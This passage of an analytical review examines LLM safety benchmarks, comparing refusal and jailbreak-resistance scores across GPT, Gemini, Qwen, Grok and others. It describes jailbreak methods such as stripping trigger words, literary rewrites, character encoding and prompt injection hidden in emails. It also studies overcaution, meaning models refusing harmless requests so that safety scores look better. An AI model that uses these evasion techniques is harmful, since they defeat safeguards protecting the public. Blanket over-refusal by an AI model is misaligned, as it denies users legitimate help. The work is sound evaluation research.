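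| Category | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

The two reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking and o3, are at or near the ceiling in every category, but the two faster models, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, are not. Although gpt-5-main came out after o3, it produced roughly four to seven times as many unsafe responses, depending on the category. It scored slightly below GPT-4o, the model it replaced, in three of the four categories, and OpenAI describes the two as close to parity.

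Whether these gaps are statistically significant depends on the number of prompts, which does not appear beside the scores. For non-violent crime, if the responses are independent, it would take about 800 prompts for the gap between the two reasoning models (0.995 and 0.985) to reach the conventional threshold of two standard errors. About 70 would be enough for the gap between gpt-5-thinking and the faster gpt-5-main.

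OpenAI reported all of these scores itself and chose the prompts, jailbreaks and graders. The scores are still good evidence that its reasoning models withstand these particular jailbreaks, but we cannot infer from them whether other developers' models would do as well.

### Five developers compared in January 2026

Comparing models from different developers requires testing them all on the same set with the same judge. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these four models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance, along with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. OpenAI has since released newer models.

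SORRY-Bench, with 440 prompts, is the closest thing in this comparison to a plain test of direct requests. Qwen3Guard, an open-weight model, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL each had a safe-response rate of 92.27%, followed by Doubao 1.8 at 90.45% and Gemini 3 Pro at 87.95%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 60.68%, with 173 responses classified as unsafe.

The top four models are hard to tell apart, with only 19 prompts, or just over two standard errors, between first place and fourth. Their scores are not close to 100%, so by the definitions above they have stagnated rather than saturated, unless 92% is near the practical limit. It could be, if the list includes some requests that developers are content for their models to answer, or if the judge marks some acceptable answers as unsafe. When Grok is included, the set clearly isn't saturated.

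Ma and colleagues also used the public StrongREJECT prompts. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL scored 96.67%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.33%, Doubao 1.8 75% and Grok 4.1 Fast 58.33%. There are two problems with the apparently wide gaps between these scores.

Some of the requests may have been disguised. Ma and colleagues describe StrongREJECT as a test of resistance to jailbreaks, and in their example of a Doubao 1.8 failure, the request is wrapped in a fictional persona. Leading models had already refused all the direct StrongREJECT prompts in early 2024, so 75% would be a surprisingly poor score if every request were direct.

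The number of prompts is also unclear. The report gives 313 as the size of the set and 331 as the number tested, but neither fits the results. For example, no whole number of safe responses out of 313 or 331 comes to 75.00%. All the scores fit a sample of 60 or a multiple of 60. If the sample was 60, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by only two responses. The SORRY-Bench scores, by contrast, all fit 440 prompts.

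The report's overall "benchmark" score is a poor guide to refusal because it averages five sets, including BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Gemini 3 Pro ranks second overall and Qwen3-VL fourth, largely because Gemini scored 99% on BBQ and Qwen 45%. Qwen did better than Gemini on SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT.

Ma and colleagues made two of the other sets harder before testing: ALERT, an English collection of risky prompts, and Flames, a Chinese one. They removed prompts that were easy for an open Qwen model, then sampled 100 from the rest. Doubao 1.8 scored highest on ALERT with 95%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 92%, although it was more than 20 points behind GPT-5.2 on StrongREJECT. Because of the filtering, these scores are weak evidence about whether the full sets are saturated. The filtering may also have put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage, since the removed prompts were easy for a related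 model.

### The same five models under attack

Ma and colleagues collected 100 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and other sources, and applied 30 attacks to each. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 attacks on 6% of the requests, Grok 4.1 Fast on 4%, Gemini 3 Pro on 2%, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8 on none.

These rates are low partly because a model passes a request only if it withstands all 30 attacks. If a model withstood each attack 91% of the time, independently, it would withstand all 30 only about 6% of the time. Each attack also came with its own judge, and some judges only checked for stock refusal phrases. A single false alarm among the 30 verdicts makes the request count as a failure. The 6% for GPT-5.2 therefore does not mean that the typical attack works 94% of the time.

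The average over all responses is more informative about a typical attack, but the reported figures look odd. According to the report, Qwen3Guard classified 80.76% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals and only 54.26% as safe. For both figures to be right, more than a quarter of all responses would have to be refusals that the judge also found unsafe. This can happen when harmful text follows a refusal, as Ma and colleagues note, but the refusal rate is higher than the safe-response rate for the other four models too. The researchers may have swapped the two columns, although their text and rankings also use the lower figure. If they did, GPT-5.2's safe-response rate under attack was about 81%.

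In either case, GPT-5.2 resisted attacks best of the five models, but its average under attack was well below the 92% it scored on SORRY-Bench. The different requests may explain part of that gap. Fixed templates had limited success, while attacks that adapted over several turns still worked against all five models.

### Differences by harm, language and type of model

A model can score near the ceiling on average and still be weak in one category. In the HarmBench results, averaged over all attacks, the Llama 2 and GPT models were weakest on misinformation, while the Baichuan 2 and Starling models were weakest on chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

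Biology was also a weak spot for OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025. OpenAI tested them on prompts from experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates, who had tried to get dangerous biological information. The safe-response rate was 0.829 for o3, 0.921 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.936 for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. On a second set, of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real use, the rates were 0.899, 0.957 and 0.968. These scores exclude the effect of the monitoring software that OpenAI runs around the models. Although gpt-5-thinking scored at least 0.995 in every StrongReject category, it gave unsafe answers to about one in thirteen of the experts' prompts.

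There is less evidence on language. No model reached 80% on the Chinese prompts from Flames, but Flames is adversarial by design and Ma and colleagues had removed the easy items, so the language may not be the cause. They compared languages more directly for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose safe-response rate under one attack was 97% in English and 3% in Chinese, but this comparison covers only one model and one attack. Their "multilingual" scores, such as 77.5% for GPT-5.2, measure how well a model classifies other people's text as safe or unsafe, not whether it refuses.

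Systems that work with images are further from the ceiling than the leading text models. On fixed prompt sets for image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 60% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 about 48%. On standard benchmarks that combine images with text, GPT-5.2 scored about 92%, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro about 83% each, and Grok 4.1 Fast, fourth of the five language models, about 68%.

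### The scores side by side

The table below gives the share of requests or responses judged safe, with each attack success rate (ASR) subtracted from 100%. Rows that use different sets, attacks or judges are not directly comparable.

| Set | Attack | Judge | Model | Tested by, date | Judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 388 behaviors | None | Researchers, by whether the model made a reasonable attempt | Claude 1, Claude 2, PaLM-2 | Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | 100% |
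| AdvBench, 388 behaviors | None | Same | GPT-4 | Same | 92.0% |
| AdvBench, 388 behaviors | Static, any of four strings | Same | Claude 2 | Same | 97.9% |
| AdvBench, 388 behaviors | Static, any of four strings | Same | GPT-4 | Same | 53.1% |
| HarmBench, standard | None | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | Claude 2.1, Llama 2 70B | Mazeika and colleagues, February 2024 | 100% |
| HarmBench, standard | None | Same | GPT-4 Turbo | Same | 93.0% |
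| HarmBench, standard | Static, prepared against GPT-4 | Same | GPT-4 Turbo | Same | 18.1% |
| HarmBench, contextual | None | Same | GPT-4 Turbo | Same | 80.0% |
| OpenAI standard set | None | OpenAI's graders | Recent OpenAI models | OpenAI, August 2025 (self-reported) | Close to 100% |
| OpenAI StrongReject | Static, known jailbreaks | OpenAI's graders | gpt-5-thinking | Same (self-reported) | 99.5–99.9% |
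| OpenAI StrongReject | Static, known jailbreaks | OpenAI's graders | o3 | Same (self-reported) | 98.5–99.5% |
| OpenAI StrongReject | Static, known jailbreaks | OpenAI's graders | gpt-5-main | Same (self-reported) | 93.4–97.8% |
| OpenAI StrongReject | Static, known jailbreaks | OpenAI's graders | GPT-4o | Same (self-reported) | 93.7–98.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, 440 prompts | None | Qwen3Guard | GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL | Ma and colleagues, January 2026 | 92.3% |
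| SORRY-Bench, 440 prompts | None | Qwen3Guard | Grok 4.1 Fast | Same | 60.7% |
| StrongREJECT, public prompts | Unclear, some possibly disguised | Qwen3Guard | GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL | Same | 96.7% |
| StrongREJECT, public prompts | Unclear, some possibly disguised | Qwen3Guard | Grok 4.1 Fast | Same | 58.3% |
| 100 requests from several sets | 30 static and adaptive attacks, all of which must fail | Each attack's own judge | GPT-5.2 | Same | 6.0% |

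## Why scores approach the ceiling

A model may refuse nearly every request in a benchmark because its safety training taught it to decline harmful requests in general. But a developer could get the same score by training the model on the benchmark itself or on close copies of its requests. The model might also be reacting to alarming words rather than to what the user wants, or be so cautious that it refuses legitimate requests as well. Or it may be more capable than earlier models and better at understanding what people ask.

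A list of harmful direct requests can't distinguish between these five explanations, but other tests can in principle. For each explanation, the table shows how a high-scoring model would respond if that explanation alone applied.

| Reason for the high score | New harmful requests, blunt wording | New harmful requests, unfamiliar wording | Harmless requests that sound alarming | Ordinary harmless requests on the same topics |
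|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training that generalizes | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Training on test items or close copies | Complies more often | Complies more often | Answers | Answers |
| Recognition of familiar wording | Refuses | Complies more often | Refuses | Answers |
| General caution | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Often refuses |

The table has no row for general capability because it leaves no distinctive pattern in a single model. Evidence for it would have to come from comparing many models and finding that refusal rises with capability even when safety training is similar.

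Real results are less clear-cut than the table, because several explanations can apply at once and testers rarely manage to change only one thing at a time.

### Training on the test items or close copies

AdvBench has been public since July 2023, and researchers have copied its prompts into later sets, so a developer could train on them without intending to. A developer might also use them deliberately, because safety training needs examples of harmful requests and a public list is a convenient source. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on the prompts, because the leading developers don't publish their training data. Even when a list is private, its owner can still train on similar requests.

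OpenAI has disclosed this kind of overlap in related tests of *prompt injection*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works, such as an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers two of these tests, one for connectors (links to services such as email) and one for function calls. OpenAI says both are splits of the data it used for training, so the scores don't represent the model's ability to withstand new attacks.

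Six months later, OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests with almost the same names in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models had saturated them. They are either the earlier tests or others from the same family. OpenAI therefore seems to have trained on data from the same source as a test, reported the scores, and retired the test once the scores reached the ceiling.

The disclosures show that a leading developer has published safety scores on data closely related to what it trained on, but they don't prove that the training caused the saturation. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the function-call test despite the overlap, and later models may have improved for other reasons. Resisting planted instructions is also a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request.

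One way to check for contamination is to rebuild a test from material that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a check on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100% on the original test. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, on which Astra scored 31.5%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 81.7% on the original and at most 5.5% on the new version.

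Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit and the scoring may differ. Tests of refusal would have the same problem. A fair check on AdvBench would need requests that were written after the model's training ended and are as blunt and harmful as the old ones. Otherwise, a lower score would be hard to interpret.

### Safety training that generalizes

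OpenAI designed its static jailbreak test of Astra partly to find out whether the model's robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI then ran all the prompts on each model without its production filters and monitoring. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals.

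| Category | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) |
| Biology, severe | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) |
| Violence, severe | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) |
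| Cybersecurity | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) |

OpenAI does not give separate scores for the held-out attacker, but the totals set a minimum for Astra's refusal rate against it. If Astra refused a share s of all the prompts in a category, and all its failures fell in the held-out half, it refused 2s − 1 of that half. Sampling error aside, Astra therefore refused at least 96% of the held-out attacker's prompts in severe biology (2 × 0.982 − 1) and at least 83% in cybersecurity, its weakest category.

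By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the held-out prompts can be at most twice its overall score, or no more than 43% in the two biology categories and moderate violence. In at least those three categories, the improvement on held-out prompts is real regardless of how the failures were distributed.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The attackers wrote these prompts to beat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also objects that Astra gets to "move last". Attackers who could practice on Astra would presumably find more weaknesses.

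The held-out attacker was new, but OpenAI does not state whether the harmful goals behind its prompts were also new, or how much its methods resembled those of the other attackers. The test is good evidence that Astra's robustness extends to prompts from an unfamiliar attacker, but weaker evidence that it extends to unfamiliar kinds of harm.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI credits new training techniques for the rise in cybersecurity refusals from 59% to 91.5%. Astra also improved against attackers that adapt over several turns. Some outside evidence on prompt injection makes it less likely that the gains are confined to OpenAI's own tests. On 1,810 attacks from an arena run by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

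### Recognition of familiar wording

Many requests on the older lists contain words or phrases that make the harm obvious. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) call these "triggering cues" and argue that people with real harmful aims rarely write so openly.

Repeated cues also help explain the near-duplicates in AdvBench. By one similarity measure Golchin and Wetter used, only about 11% of the set was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems.

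To find out how much the cues matter, they had GPT-5.1 remove the alarming language from each request while keeping its aim and details. After removing near-duplicates, they sent the original and rewritten requests to ten models, and GPT-5.1 judged the responses. A response to a rewritten request counted as a success only if it was both unsafe, given the original aim, and practically useful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per request, averaged over the ten models.

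| Set | Requests | ASR, original wording | ASR, after one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench, standard | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

A model's attack success rate (ASR) on the original AdvBench requests poorly predicted its ASR after the requests were rewritten. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an ASR of zero on the originals. After one rewrite, GPT-4o's ASR rose to 81% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 96%, the highest of the ten models. Grok 4 had the highest ASR on the originals, 18%, and it rose to 91%.

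The rewrites often change the setting of a request as well as its vocabulary, so these results don't isolate the effect of wording. A model may comply because neutral words hide the harm or because the new setting makes the request look innocent. GPT-5.1 also both wrote and judged the rewritten requests, so if it misclassified a rewrite as keeping its harmful aim, it could repeat the error when judging the answer. Golchin and Wetter did compare the judge with human ratings. They work at Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the finding that existing datasets are poor.

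#### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues reported a similar experiment on more recent models. They took harmful tasks from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite each one in five literary and scholarly styles that concealed the harmful goal without changing it. Each attempt uses one static message, and none of the prompts target a particular model.

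Across 31 models, the attack success rate per response was 3.84% on the original tasks and 55.75% overall after rewriting (another passage gives 55.14% for the rewritten prompts). The least effective style succeeded 37% of the time and the most effective about 65%. Rates varied more between models, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.4 at 30.2%.

The results also show that the original tasks reveal little about the differences between developers. Anthropic's models complied with 16.7% of the rewritten prompts, up 14 points from just under 3% of the originals. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 complied with 74.1%, up 72.5 points from just under 2%. Moonshot looks marginally safer on the original tasks, but its compliance rate on the rewritten ones is 57 points higher than Anthropic's.

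Three open-weight models judged each response by majority vote, and human reviewers handled uncertain cases. Parts of this procedure probably inflate the ASR on rewritten prompts. Galisai and colleagues told the judges to mark a response unsafe when in doubt, and they defined a safe response as including an explicit or implicit refusal. That definition works well for blunt requests, because a safe answer to one is nearly always a refusal. But the rewritten prompts give the model an analytical task, which it could complete harmlessly without refusing anything. Such an answer fits neither the safe nor the unsafe definition well, so the judges might mark it unsafe.

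The judges also saw only the response, not the request, so they could not check whether it served the original goal. All three judges are among the 31 models tested, and one, DeepSeek-V3.2, also wrote the prompts.

The study did not test harmless tasks rewritten in the same five styles. These would have shown how often the judges flag innocent answers, and whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the disguised harm or refused prompts because they looked strange. Without them, the study can't rule out general caution as a reason for the model's low ASR.

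The added task is a second problem. A model may fail to detect the harm in unfamiliar prose, or it may detect the harm and continue because the prompt also includes a demanding task. Either would be a weakness in its safety training, but only the first would be due to the wording.

#### Evidence that wording is only part of it

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests harm and wording separately. The researchers assembled four groups of 120 prompts:

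- AdvBench requests that contain a word from a fixed list of trigger words;
- AdvBench requests that contain none of these words;
- harmless requests written to sound harmful; and
- ordinary harmless instructions.

They registered the design in advance and fitted a logistic regression to estimate how harm and alarming wording each changed the odds of a refusal. Harm multiplied the odds by about 167 (coefficient 5.12), and alarming wording multiplied them by about 9 (coefficient 2.20).

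Two limitations weaken this result as a reply to the rewriting studies. First, an AdvBench request with no listed trigger word may still state its aim plainly, so "clean" wording here is not necessarily disguised. Second, all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, so a model that had trained on AdvBench and merely recognized its entries would also produce a large coefficient for harm.

In the narrower field of child safety, *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding harm-associated words to queries significantly changed the behavior of five of six models. This tests vocabulary more directly than rewriting whole requests does, and is good evidence that single words can influence a model. However, it can't show how much of a near-perfect AdvBench score they account for.

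Models very likely score near the ceiling partly because they recognize familiar wording. This recognition probably explains less than the jumps of 50 to 80 points suggest, because the rewrites in both studies changed more than the wording and the judges may have counted some harmless answers as harmful.

### General caution

To rule out blanket refusal, a tester also has to send harmless requests on the same topics and in the same form. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) re-examines a common type of static attack using the paired harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench.

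In this attack, the tester encodes a request by substituting unusual characters and uses a surrounding template to tell the model that the request is encoded. Researchers normally send only harmful requests this way. Zhang and colleagues sent both harmful and harmless requests, first as plain text and then encoded, to four small open-weight models. A language model judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives the share of requests refused.

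| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

All four models refused encoded harmful requests at rates between 0.91 and 0.99. Llama, which looks safest by this measure, refused encoded harmless requests at exactly the same rate, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the *harm gap*. Under this encoding, the gap was zero for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen, which tied with Mistral for the lowest refusal rate on harmful requests.

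When the researchers put ordinary, unencoded text in the same template, they found that the template caused most of the loss in two of the four models and the characters caused most of it in a third.

A test with only harmful requests can also miss progress. Zhang and colleagues followed one published training recipe from its first stage to its last. Refusal of encoded harmful requests went from 0.99 to 0.94, which was not a statistically clear change. Over the same stages, the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46 because the model refused fewer harmless requests.

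The models are old and small, and the results depend on the encoding. With a different set of characters, Llama's harm gap was 0.18 rather than zero. The plain-text columns also suggest that general caution isn't the main reason for high scores on direct requests, since three of the four models refused over 90% of the harmful requests but at most 16% of the harmless ones. The study shows that a high refusal rate on harmful requests alone can't rule out general caution.

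For the newest commercial models, the Astra card has matched figures in one field. OpenAI tested its models on severe, dual-use and harmless biology prompts:

| Model | Severe: safe responses | Dual-use: safe responses | Harmless: no over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.6% | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
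| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while refusals of harmless biology prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Astra is slightly more cautious, but it still answers nearly 98% of the harmless prompts, so its near-perfect score does not come from refusing everything. GPT-5.5 Thinking refused the most harmless prompts of the six models, yet it gave unsafe responses to severe prompts more often than any GPT-6 model.

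Caution is a more plausible explanation for GPT-6 Luna, whose over-refusal rate in this test is nearly four times that of GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Elsewhere in the card, the company reports that its GPT-6 models are less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests. Both statements may be true if Luna is more cautious about biology than about most other topics.

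OpenAI's harmless biology prompts don't use jailbreaks, so they can't show whether Astra refuses anything that looks like an attack. Testing this would require comparing harmful requests with harmless ones in the same adversarial form, as Zhang and colleagues did for encoded prompts.

### General capability

A more capable model may be better at working out what a user wants and at applying its developer's rules. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, and warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. The paper covered many kinds of safety benchmark, however, and resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend much less on capability.

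In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute plotted each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against its resistance to attack in a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan. More capable models tended to resist slightly better. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, according to the summary published with the talk).

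Davies attributes most of the improvement to the companies' targeted investment in defenses such as extra classifiers around the model and more robustness training. His team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. He acknowledges that time is a rough measure, and the team eventually broke every model it tried.

Davies also compared jailbreaking times within a single model. Jailbreaking it took around five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability can't explain this thirtyfold difference, because the model was the same in both cases. Davies attributes the difference to the company's dedicated work on biological misuse.

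The OpenAI results support him. GPT-6 Luna refused 74% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater knowledge of biology can't explain the gap, because Luna scored below Sol on all the tests that OpenAI uses to identify high biological capability. Some of the gap reflects Luna's greater caution, and some reflects the choice of prompts, which the attackers had aimed at earlier models.

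Davies measured resistance to attack. Capability may matter more for direct requests, but there is little evidence that it does. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between robustness and size within a model family. In Golchin and Wetter's test on the original AdvBench wording, the small GPT-4o mini complied with 1% of the requests and Grok 4 with 18%.

A lack of capability can raise a score. When Zhang and colleagues used their second encoding, Mistral 7B could not read the text and refused every request, harmful or harmless. A more capable model might have understood the encoded requests and complied.

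### Which explanations can hold together

Most of the five explanations can apply to the same model. Training on close copies of a benchmark's prompts may even cause a model to rely on familiar wording, since a model that sees the same phrases in thousands of examples may learn to recognize the phrases instead of the harm. Golchin and Wetter suspect that this has happened, and that developers' internal tests share the weakness. Their evidence is indirect. They designed their rewriting method by studying only public datasets, and it worked on models from every developer they tried.

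Safety training can also generalize to some new conditions but not others. Astra's robustness extends to an attacker it did not train against, but how it would handle requests in an unfamiliar literary style is unclear, since the two rewriting studies did not include Astra. General caution can accompany real improvement, as it seems to in GPT-6 Luna, and capability can help a model apply its training without being the main reason it refuses.

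The explanations for near-ceiling scores exclude each other only in their extreme versions. If a model's compliance rises sharply when harmful requests are reworded but the harm stays the same, it has not learned to refuse harmful requests in general. Blanket refusal does not explain a model's score if the model answers nearly all harmless requests written in the same format as the harmful ones.

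Safety training is clearly the main reason the leading models score near the ceiling on blunt, direct requests. In the HarmBench results above, Zephyr 7B, which had no such training, complied with most of these requests. It is less certain how well the training works beyond direct requests, and the rewriting studies suggest that for many models it works less well than their scores on direct requests imply. It is also unknown how much contamination contributes to AdvBench scores, because the OpenAI disclosures concern other tests.

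## What a near-zero attack success rate does and does not show

Suppose a developer reports that a model gave almost no harmful answers to the requests on a public list, and concludes that the model is robust against misuse. The score describes one list under one set of conditions. The conclusion covers everyone who might ever try to misuse the model, and it follows only if several other things are true:

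1. The tester ran enough trials for failures to show up.
2. The behaviors on the list represent real misuse.
3. The attacks represent what real attackers do.
4. The judge misses few harmful responses.
5. The model behaves the same way outside the test.

Each of these premises has a reasonable defense, but how well it holds depends on the harm and the attacker.

### Enough trials

A model that fails rarely can pass a short test by luck. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, it gives n safe responses in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

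upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails on none of the 520 behaviors in AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. The usual shortcut, 3/n, gives 0.58%. If the true rate were above 0.57%, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Whether one in 174 is a low rate depends on how often people try. An attack that works 0.5% of the time is within the bound, but a simple script can send 200 requests in minutes, and if the tries are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%.

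Both calculations assume that results on different prompts are independent. This assumption fails in several ways, one of which is that AdvBench contains near-duplicate prompts. If near-duplicates always got the same verdict, the 520 prompts would amount to 58 trials, one for each unique behavior that Mazeika and colleagues counted, and the upper bound would rise to about 5%. The real correlation is presumably weaker. Kaur suggests a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

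Repeated attempts at one behavior are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and some behaviors are harder than others. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 0.5% could mean that attacks always succeed on one behavior in 200 and never on the rest, so someone who wants one particular answer would gain nothing by asking again. The developer may also suspend the account long before the 200th attempt.

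Published results don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled 1,640 responses, five per prompt, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to someone who sends a single request.

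### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur turns the question of sample size into one about belief. She compares two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, the model produces harm at rate p. Under acceptable risk, the rate is half of that. If a test of n independent prompts finds no harm, the *likelihood ratio* is:

ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio of 0.1 divides the odds by ten. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which any one result could move the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list, the result most favorable to the model is no successful attacks, so the ratio above sets the ceiling on evidence of safety.

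| Harm rate under elevated risk | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

Someone who starts with a 50% probability of elevated risk and worries about a harm rate of 1% should lower that probability to about 7% after 520 prompts with no harmful response. If the worry is a rate of 0.1%, the probability falls only to about 44%.

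Kaur also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, because a run with no failures is good evidence about frequent harms. A model that produced harm in 1% of cases would almost never complete AdvBench without a failure, so a developer whose model completes it without one can fairly claim more than a tenfold update against that rate. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any in current system cards.

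A tenfold update supports a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, but it doesn't make either rate safe. Even at 0.5%, the rate of the "acceptable" model in this comparison, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

Kaur also calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, zero failures on 520 prompts provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favor the safer hypothesis, because a tester would expect about five failures at that rate. By her formulas, a single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than zero failures only when the harm rate in question is between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%.

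The size of the update needed depends on the stakes. Kaur shows that a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs a hundredfold update. This takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%. She takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit. Below a rate of about 0.0014%, even that many clean trials would not halve the odds. She doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, since the real rates are mostly unmeasured and those in her tables are assumptions.

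Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A list of prompts can therefore give useful evidence about a single model even when it is far too short to rank two models with low harm rates.

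A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones is more efficient than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's earlier hypothetical example, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the previous answers. This approach also requires measuring how often the method works on a model known to be unsafe, which Kaur finds laboratories almost never report.

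### Behaviors that represent real misuse

These bounds apply only to requests like the ones on the list. A model that fails mainly on other kinds of requests could have no failures on the list and still fail often in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. But most of those users presumably weren't trying to do harm, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lists resemble real misuse. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

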